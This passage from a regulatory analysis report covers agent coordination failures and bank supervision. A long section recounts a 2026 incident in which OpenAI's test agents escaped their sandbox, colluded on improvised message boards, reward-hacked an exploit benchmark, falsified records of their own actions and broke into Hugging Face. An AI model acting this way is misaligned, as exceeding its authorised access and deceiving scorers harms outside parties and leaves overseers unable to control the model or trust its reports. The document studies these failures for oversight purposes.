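The remedies depended on the cause. Nobody was setting priorities for the computing budget, and adding a team lead improved its use. In the group orders, giving one agent sole control of checkout made almost no difference, because that agent could still order without reading its messages. Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when the task was just run again. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95% across all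 scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%.

These are failures of coordination, and most would break no law. They could become compliance failures if a firm owed a duty to each user. Suppose the bank gives every complainant a separate agent, and all the agents compete for a few human reviewers. Each agent can pursue its own customer's case properly while the most urgent cases miss a legal deadline. A regulator that checks the agents individually could find no fault with any of them.

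### What a firm could measure

Each factor in the reproduction number corresponds to something a firm can record. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) offers some support for this approach. Its model predicts how errors spread through a multi-agent system from measurements of individual agents and how they communicate, without access to the final outputs.

To measure contacts, a firm needs to know which agents actually read each other's messages, notes and files, and how often. A diagram of the intended links may be incomplete. In an audit of publicly available set-ups for testing agents, Wu and colleagues found supposedly separate runs that could exchange data over a shared network or overwrite results in a shared folder. They recommend placing a harmless marker in one run and checking whether another can read it. R depends on the volume of communication as well as the number of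 links. Niu and colleagues show that, in a uniform group, adding recipients does not raise R if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among them.

Reducing contacts also gives agents fewer chances to correct each other's errors. In an example from Niu and colleagues, each agent has a 65% chance of being right on its own and needs the opinions of 16 others for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. A firm may therefore prefer to reduce adoption or speed up correction.

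To measure adoption, a firm can compare how many agents acted on a faulty instruction after reading it with how many similar agents acted the same way without reading it. It can do this safely by putting a deliberate error into a test copy of the system. Small tests give imprecise estimates. If five of 50 exposed agents adopt the error, the estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. With six contacts per round and three rounds, R could be between about 0.8 and 3.8, so the firm would not know whether the error would spread or die out.

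Time to correction should run from the first deviation until the affected agents stop passing it on. Suppose the refund agents read the shared notes every hour and an employee checks the notes at the end of an eight-hour day. A bad note written at the start of the day can spread for eight rounds, which gives an R of 4.8. With the same contacts and adoption, the bank would have to correct the problem within about 100 minutes to keep R below 1, so a daily check is too slow.

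The firm should record time to detection separately, because agents can notice a problem without fixing it. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) placed a misaligned agent in teams of four playing a cooking game. The other agents named the culprit in at least 88% of games, but the team tended to recover only when the message that named it also explained what had gone wrong. Telling agents to watch more closely for a culprit reduced performance by 37.5% in teams that had none.

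Correction also has to include the records the faulty agent left behind. According to *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors are harder to correct late because false information builds up in the material agents reuse, and detecting an error does not reliably contain it unless the system also isolates it or reverses its effects. For the bank, this means deleting the note, resetting the agents that read it and reopening the claims they refused.

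The supporting studies used simulations and test tasks, so a regulator would need to check whether these three measurements predict breaches in working firms. But the measurements can change before a breach occurs. If the refund agents each had two contacts per round before the bank introduced the shared notes and six afterwards, R would rise from 0.6 to 1.8 before any agent had broken a rule.

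## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the warnings before it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. The agents were supposed to work separately, but hundreds of them organised the intrusion on a message board they had improvised. Unlike in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the agents produced the unsafe work themselves and passed it on.

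OpenAI had trained the models and was running the agents, so it could inspect them far more closely than a bank can inspect a refund agent built on another company's model. Even so, it had seen warning signs since May and did not understand what they meant until the agents had attacked an outside company.

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which released a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

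| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed at the time, on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Nobody mentioned |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet from tasks meant to be offline | An internal team saw some of this around that date |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of a shared software service | Nobody until 5 July |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
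| 4–6 July | The service fails, and OpenAI repairs it | Incident responders |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations | – |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Nobody mentioned |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | – |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate | Security staff |
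| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | – |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | – |

Accounts differ on when the intrusion began, partly because they date it from different events. The agents reached the internet on 8 July. On 9 July they took over a customer's program running on Modal, a cloud computing service. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday 11 July. This fits Hugging Face's description of a weekend attack, relayed in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* puts the escape in late July, but that is when the public learned of it.

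### Unauthorised messages in May

The first messages came from agents in training. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it couldn't obtain, so it used OpenAI's shared service for installing software to leave a note asking other agents for the file. Other agents found the note, added their own and began to exchange information. By 26 May, agents had used that information to reach the internet.

Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what it concluded or whom it told. The company says only that it did not yet understand the wider implications.

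In May, the team knew about both a note asking for a missing file and internet access from a task meant to be offline. The note was weak evidence of danger, but the internet access was much stronger evidence because it showed that a barrier had failed, regardless of the agent's goal.

OpenAI learned other facts only when it reviewed old records after the intrusion. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training task had used other people's login details, which were exposed online, to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no link between this incident and the July attack, but anyone who knew of it in May would have had reason to contact Hugging Face.

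The review also covered a training run that helped produce the model chiefly responsible for the attack. Agents in that run increasingly probed parts of their environment that they had no legitimate reason to use, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Counting unauthorised messages would not have revealed this rise. Detecting it required grading the messages by severity, which OpenAI did only afterwards.

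### The alert of 27 June

In late June, agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

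OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps the activity seemed expected because it came from a test meant to make agents hack. But the test called for hacking an assigned target, and these agents were working together and moving through OpenAI's own network.

The staff did not know that agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before. That came to light on 5 July, so it would be unfair to judge the decision as if they had known. But they knew enough to see that the separation between agents had failed. OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts its staff were handling, so it is hard to tell how much this one stood out.

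### The outage and the repair

Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They shut the service down, cancelled the agents' login details and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the service's maker. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

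The rebuilt service blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, which gave some reason to think the repair had worked. But just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Later that day they used a different method to start a new message board in the same service.

The repair addressed a security flaw but not the agents' behaviour, and the rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the board or its significance, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders had identified it on 27 June.

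Wiping the board could not undo what the models had already learned. Some of the agents that rebuilt it ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. When training has rewarded a behaviour, newly started agents may repeat it without reading the old messages. The developer therefore has to correct the model as well as delete the messages and reset the agents. A firm that only uses the model cannot make that correction.

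### The scale of the intrusion

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between its first message on 8 July and the end of 13 July, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale.

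More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them soon took part, some perhaps only briefly.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have measured this risk before the tests began. A bank could similarly count the complaints that its refund agent must close but cannot validly resolve under the refund policy.

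The agents were reward hacking: they were trying to get passing marks on these tasks by deceiving the automated scorer. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. Agents had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours of starting the board, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

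The clearest warnings were in the agents' written reasoning. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to join. One stopped because it thought it should not harm real systems, but resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It took this as authorisation, which the other agent had no authority to give. OpenAI had automatic monitors that read such reasoning but was not running them on these evaluations.

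A human reviewer would have had little time to intervene once the attack began. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 servers in all and copied four private code repositories.

### How OpenAI discovered its own role

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

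OpenAI's alert on 19 July came more than eight days after data was first extracted. It concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, and nothing in it indicated that Hugging Face was involved. The two companies made the connection a day later, when they compared evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had saved, some of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI system.

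Responders began shutting down the evaluation at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the security monitoring tool, and took administrator control of a research cluster.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July did not mention the earlier warnings. The public heard about the months of messages on 5 August, when OpenAI executives spoke at the Black Hat security conference (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*). The technical report, published three weeks later, described the June alert and the staff's response.

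### The outside investigation and its limits

OpenAI invited the METR and Redwood researchers in before it had finished its own investigation. They spent six days on site over three visits, after an initial plan for two, and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July.

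OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the May messages. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, or how good OpenAI's own inquiry was. The 27 June alert fell within the period, but the agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, not how staff responded. Apart from advisers OpenAI hired, nobody outside the company has published a check on its account of who saw the early signs.

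Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, called the access "highly limited in scope". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the site that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's technical report contains none of its employees' reasoning. This is a serious gap because readers cannot properly assess the decision of 27 June without knowing why the staff made it.

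Wijk and colleagues are open about further limits:

- **Editorial control:** OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was lost.
- **Incentives:** They took no payment but used free model access worth about $400,000. They also kept in mind that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing.
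- **Analysis by AI:** They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They could not rule out that it misled them.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified some record of their own actions, apparently in small tests aimed at deceiving the scorer. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. These statements could both be true if the logs accurately recorded results that the agents had already falsified. Supervisors therefore have reason to compare an agent's log with a record that the agent cannot influence, such as a bank's own ledger of payments.

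### OpenAI's explanation and promised changes

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The individual factors were less rare than the attack itself. The company's review found that cheating and probing were increasing during training, and researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May.

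The company also accepts that it responded poorly to the early signs. Its technical report says that some of them "could have" led to an earlier response, while the post it published the same day says they "should have".

After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model and paused some training of its newest models. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI has promised stronger isolation for agents, training that rewards them for stopping when a task is broken, and clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. It now requires automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations.

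OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI also used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If both limits had applied on 19 July, the pause would have come by about 13:03, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. The rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June, when staff established that the alert was genuine and still let the evaluation run. That would have depended on whether the behaviour counted as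 severe, and OpenAI was still defining those categories in August.

### What public authorities were told

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time of its disclosure on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not say which agencies it had contacted.

OpenAI's own notices to authorities are harder to trace. When The National (2026) asked on 23 July whether the company had informed federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment, and neither the White House cyber office nor OpenAI had replied by publication. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Neither of the documents OpenAI published on 26 August names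 an authority it informed, gives the date of a notice or cites a legal duty to notify.

California requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. They noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Evidence of falsified records came out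 on 26 August, after the hearing. Even if the duty had applied, a 15-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act made the incident reportable. It is unclear when OpenAI gave notice, but the European Commission was in talks with the company by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The AI Office has since sent OpenAI a formal request for information because it considered the company's voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,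 Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to the same summary.

Other authorities also opened inquiries. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). In September, more than ten weeks after the alert of 27 June, Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and said it had been reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

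## Where information about risk is lost between agent and regulator

OpenAI trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face and ran them on its own network, yet its staff misjudged the alert of June 2026. A regulator is much further from the agents it supervises. When a bank's refund agent does something, the action becomes an entry in a log, then a finding by the bank's staff, then a line in a report to the regulator, and detail is lost at each step.

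Suppose a customer asks a bank to refund a fee that the bank posted late. The bank's agent queries the database for her daily balances, but the query times out. The agent then refuses the refund on the ground that the fee caused no overdraft. This happens to be true, so the customer loses nothing. But the agent's guess is a small warning sign, because the next time the database is slow, the agent may refuse somebody whom the bank has a duty to repay.

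### What supervision takes for granted

Reed and colleagues argue that current regulation rests on three assumptions: that a firm can assess and control the risks of its activities and the technology it buys, that humans make and carry out its decisions, and that the firm can explain its decisions and failures. If all three hold, a regulator can supervise from a distance and question the firm afterward.

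To manage a risk, a firm needs both to know about it and to have some control over it. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only when the same party has both. In the near miss, knowledge and control were split among three parties. The developer may know that its model tends to fill gaps in data with plausible guesses, the integrator decided how long the agent should wait for the database, and only the bank knows that a wrong refusal would break a rule.

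The assumption about human decisions matters because many rules require something like "reasonable care" without defining it. Judges and supervisors can apply such a rule to a clerk because they know what competent human work looks like, but they lack that knowledge of an agent's work. Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an agent to do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. To apply that standard to the refund agent, the bank would need to know how often its clerks refused valid claims. If it never measured this before the agent took over, it has no baseline.

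None of these assumptions was ever fully accurate, since banks have long depended on software they did not write and could not inspect. But conventional software repeats the same error in the same conditions, which makes the error easier to find and explain. Microsoft, which sells AI to regulated firms, funded the study, although the study's proposal to regulate suppliers does not obviously serve Microsoft's interests.

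### From the action to the record

The integrator's choice of what to log determines whether any trace of the near miss survives. A log of completed actions contains only a refusal. A log that relies on the agent's own summary might contain "balances checked, no overdraft", which is worse than no record because it would reassure a reviewer. Only a log of every request and reply would show that the database never responded.

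Even a complete log may not show why the agent refused. It could have treated the missing balances as zero overdrafts or misread the policy. Asking the agent would not settle this, because its explanation may not match the real cause.

Running the case again may not settle the matter either, because the agent can respond differently each time. But the bank can repeat the case many times in a test copy with the database switched off. If the agent refuses the refund in 30 of 100 attempts, the bank knows that slow responses are dangerous, even if it cannot explain the refusals. The assumption that firms can explain each failure is therefore weaker than the assumption that they can measure a risk.

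### From the record to the firm's staff

Somebody at the firm still has to read the record. Suppose that a smaller firm's agent handles 10,000 cases a month, that 10 of them contain a breach, and that reviewers read a random 1%. Each breach has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that reviewers see at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Over three months there are 30 breaches, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. In about three out of four quarters, the firm could truthfully report that its reviewers had found no breaches.

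| Share of cases read | Cases read per month | Chance of seeing a breach in one month | Chance over three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 500 | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 65% | 96% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 94% | Over 99% |

Reviewers would have to read about 26% of all cases to have a 95% chance of catching a breach within a month, and this would use up much of the labour the agent was meant to save.

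Finding no breach in 100 random cases also doesn't show that breaches are rare. The true rate could plausibly still be almost 3%, or nearly 300 breaches a month instead of 10. These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every breach they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding one in a month falls to about 5%. Reviewers would almost certainly pass the near miss, because the refusal was correct under the policy.

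The firm is much more likely to find a breach by reading the same number of cases if it knows what to look for. Suppose the agent refuses a claim after a failed database request in 200 cases a month, and these cases include 8 of the 10 breaches. If the firm reads a random 100 of them, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one breach. But the firm can select these cases only if its log includes failed requests and somebody already suspects they matter. It still needs a random sample to find problems nobody has thought of.

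Reviewers also need enough time, the expertise to understand what they read and the authority to act on it. Reed and colleagues warn that review without these gives only the appearance of control.

### From a finding to its cause

Now suppose that a reviewer does find a wrongful refusal after a slow database response. The bank has to decide whether this was an isolated error, so it asks the integrator, which may in turn ask the developer. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm may never learn about a risk that its suppliers built into the system:

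- The supplier knows about the risk but keeps the information confidential.
- The supplier does not know that it created a risk.
- The risk comes from a combination of technologies and appears only when the firm uses the system.

The refund case could easily belong to the last group. The developer tested its model on complete data. The integrator set a two-second limit for database requests so customers would not have to wait. The bank's database slows down at the end of each month, when many fees fall due. Each choice was reasonable, and none of the three organisations could have found the problem by examining only its own part.

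A firm can ask for more information in its contracts. The FCA's outsourcing rules already require firms to make sure that a supplier discloses developments that could materially affect its service, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues say these rules have encouraged outsourcing companies to offer terms tailored to financial firms, but they expect AI suppliers to resist similar terms for agents because an agent's unwanted actions are hard to predict. That is a fair reason to refuse to guarantee good behaviour, but not to withhold known weaknesses or notice of an update, which a supplier can provide without predicting what the agent will do.

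Disclosure also works only if the bank knows what to ask for and the developer understands why a bank would want it. A developer that has never handled an overdraft complaint may not see why missing balances matter.

Supervisors normally use breaches to learn what other firms should guard against. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may converge on the same behaviour at different firms. If they do, a breach at one bank is a reason to check the others. Reed and colleagues also think that learning from breaches works badly for agents, because one breach offers little insight into whether the same service, or a similar one, will behave that way again. Given the risk of convergence, this seems too strong, but a single breach doesn't show how often a failure happens. To find out how often slow database responses lead to wrongful refusals, the bank has to examine many such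 responses, and another bank with a faster database may get a different answer.

### From the firm to the regulator

The bank's quarterly return leaves out most of this detail. It records only the number of complaints and the share that the bank upheld, so it can't show that the agent reached a correct refusal by guessing. The reviewer's wrongful refusal, if it is counted at all, only adds one to a total.

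Totals of recorded breaches can mislead a supervisor who compares firms. Suppose two banks each handle 10,000 cases a month, with 10 breaches among them, but one bank reads 1% of its cases and the other reads 25%. Over a year, the first bank will find about one breach and the second about 30. A regulator that sees only these totals will conclude that the more careful bank is much worse. If it also asks how many cases each bank read, it can estimate a breach rate of about 0.1% at both, although one breach is too few for a reliable estimate at the first bank.

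#### The incentive to look less

The more careful bank has also created 30 records that a regulator or a customer's lawyer could use against it. Reed and colleagues argue that a firm which monitors very little can plausibly plead ignorance, while one that monitors thoroughly cannot and may have to intervene whenever it finds a problem. The incentive to avoid monitoring is strongest when the information would arrive too late to prevent the harm but could still prove that the firm was responsible.

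They infer this from how the rules work and present no data on firms that cut back their monitoring. Firms also have incentives to monitor. EU data protection law requires an organisation to demonstrate that it complies, so having no records is a problem. Some authorities are more lenient with firms that report their own failures. A bank that overlooks a fault in its refund agent will also have more customers to repay when the fault comes to light.

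These counterweights make it risky for a firm not to monitor at all. They do less to discourage a firm from monitoring only a little, because reviewing a 1% sample looks responsible, costs little and usually finds nothing. A regulator that hasn't said how much review it expects will struggle to criticise the firm for choosing 1%.

#### One finding under several regimes

A single finding can also create several legal problems. Suppose that a bank lends in both the UK and the EU and monitors its credit agent because the FCA expects it to. The bank discovers that the agent rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than other applicants with similar finances. Reed and colleagues note that bias found in this way could count at once as:

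- a breach of the FCA's rules;
- a violation of data protection law, which requires the bank to process personal data fairly;
- a breach of Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act if the bank keeps using the agent, because a firm must suspend a high-risk system when it has reason to think that risks may exist.

Equality law and consumer credit law may also apply. Before the bank monitored the agent, each authority would have had to ask whether the bank should have known about the bias, but now a dated document proves that it knew.

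Overlapping rules, which firms faced long before they used agents, affect what regulators learn. A bank that discriminates has no good claim to withhold the evidence, but an employee who expects one sentence in a report to lead to three investigations has a reason to word it vaguely or send it to the lawyers first. Each authority may then receive only the part that concerns it. In the UK, the FCA, the Information Commissioner, the communications regulator Ofcom and the competition authority coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but coordination across borders is harder.

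Reports can omit important information even when the law prescribes what they should cover. In December 2025 Ofcom reviewed the first risk assessments that online platforms had to produce under the UK's Online Safety Act. Reed and colleagues report that many platforms left out important information about governance and did not clearly identify who was responsible for the assessment. The review suggests that a reporting duty alone does not guarantee usable information, though it was not about agents.

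### The accountability gap and the senior managers regime

If nobody at the firm chose to refuse the refund, a regulator may struggle to decide whom to hold responsible. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, approaches this problem through the role that remains for the human:

| Human role | What the AI does | How well the senior managers regime works |
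|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Effectively |
| Collaborator | Works alongside the human | Effectively |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the human decides | Effectively, if the human can challenge the recommendation |
| Approver | Prepares an action for the human to authorise | Oversight becomes harder |
| Observer | Acts within set limits while the human monitors | Control becomes hard to prove |

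The bank's staff are observers of the refund agent. At this end of the scale, according to Mills, the regulator may be unable to identify who was in fact responsible for a decision's outcome. The people formally responsible may also lack "meaningful human control".

The senior managers regime is the UK's main answer. Financial firms must assign responsibility for key areas of their business to named individuals approved by the FCA, and a formal statement sets out each person's responsibilities. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their areas. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the authorities can also act against a manager who breaks their conduct rules, for example by not taking reasonable steps to keep the business under effective control.

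The regime determines in advance who is accountable for the agent. If the bank's head of complaints is responsible for refunds, she must answer for wrongful refusals whether the cause was the model, the time limit or the database. Mills adds that a firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business, which is harder when an individual is accountable.

The regulator cannot necessarily hold her liable for every wrongful refusal, because the test is whether her precautions were reasonable. Suppose she approved the 1% sample. She could easily have found out that it had only a 10% chance of revealing any of the 10 monthly breaches, but she had no official figure to compare this with. The supervisor would have to judge whether she should have asked for a larger sample, better logs or more information from the developer. The regime therefore closes the formal part of the gap by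 naming a person, but leaves open how much that person must know and control.

HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect a level of understanding from them. Both positions are defensible up to a point. Nobody can trace every decision of a large model, but a head of complaints can find out what the agent does when its data is missing, and she should not deploy it until she has.

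Mills points to two developments that could make a senior manager's job easier: less opaque models, and better tools for checking a system before and during use. Neither would define reasonable steps. *The Mills Review*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, concludes that the review does not specifically address what counts as reasonable steps, and that the coming reforms of the regime are not expected to either. Those reforms focus on reducing the regime's burden. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* describes an ambition, shared with the financial regulators, to cut that burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability robust.

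### Whether existing rules are enough

Many firms and some regulators think that existing rules already cover agents and that new ones would be premature. Mills received 140 written submissions. Respondents wanted clarity about how the rules apply but did not ask for changes to the overall framework, and no firm argued for changing how the senior managers regime assigns accountability. Firms have an interest in avoiding new duties, but unclear duties also cause them problems, so their answer deserves some weight.

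Regulators have good reasons to wait. Rules about outcomes apply whatever technology a firm uses, and a customer denied a refund suffers the same loss whether a clerk or an agent refused it. Detailed rules can also become outdated quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between the start of the review in late 2025 and its publication in July 2026. Reed and colleagues similarly criticise the EU AI Act for fixing procedures that may not suit a particular use and for missing risks that nobody foresaw in 2024. Very few UK financial firms yet have agents that act with little human involvement.

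Reed and colleagues want considerable reform, but they conclude that required outcomes, guidance and internal governance remain suitable tools. The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, and it helps to consider responsibility, clarity and information separately.

There is a strong case that existing rules already make firms responsible for their agents, so a new law saying so would add little. The Dutch data protection regulator has already rejected the excuse that no human made the decision. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use agents, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports.

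The FCA's expectations are becoming clearer, though slowly. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), the committee wanted the guidance to include the level of assurance that the FCA expects from senior managers when AI could cause harm. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice.

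Lawyers disagree about how useful these examples are. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in an article republished as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and to be ready to prove they meet the FCA's expectations. It notes that firms had found it hard to apply the existing rules to AI in new situations. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports that Rundle, a partner at another law firm, thinks the examples reveal little about what the regulator expects.

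The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November and set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes the regulator's main concern as agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, rather than only giving information. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation. This focus helps a company deciding whether it may offer an agent at all, but a bank that already has permission to handle refunds is more likely to need help with how closely to watch its agent.

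The argument that existing rules are enough is weakest on information. A rule can make the bank responsible for all 10 wrongful refusals even if nobody knows they happened. But regulators don't always need new rules for agents to fill this gap. A supervisor can ask ordinary questions about a bank's controls, such as how many cases its staff read, how they chose them, whether the logs include failed requests and what happens when data is missing.

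Information that only the developer has is harder for the FCA to obtain, because it reaches most suppliers only through their contracts with firms. The main exception is the critical third parties regime, under which the Treasury can designate a supplier if the failure of its services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. A designated supplier must assess itself and undergo a review every year, and must test how it would cope with disruption. The Treasury Committee wants the government to designate major AI providers. Designation would help with a serious outage, but a model that sometimes guesses when a database is slow would be unlikely to threaten the financial system, even if thousands of customers lost refunds.

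Some risks are also invisible to any single firm. If ten banks use the same model, each may see a slight rise in refusals and put it down to chance. Mills concludes that regulators need to use their own AI tools to look for such patterns across firms, and may need more powers to deal with harm that spreads between firms. The review therefore gives only qualified support for leaving the rules alone. Mills calls the framework sound but expects that parts of it will have to change as firms approach full autonomy.

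Mills recommends that the FCA track how people at firms move from operator and collaborator roles to approver and observer roles, so that it can judge when that point has come. The UK authorities' last two surveys of AI in finance were two years apart, and surveys that infrequent could miss much of the change.

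## Testing and risk classification before deployment

A regulator that will see little of an agent after deployment has good reason to ask about it beforehand. Someone must then judge how much harm the agent could do and how much testing that risk requires. Authorities have published a good deal on assessing potential harm, but they mostly let firms set their own numbers for testing, even though simple statistics show that a short test proves little.

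### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. On 4 November 2026, it published *Super Intelligence*, a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and customer service.

The OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. It defines SI as the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and cites a recent executive order. This definition includes even a basic refund agent, whereas "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means a system far more capable than any human.

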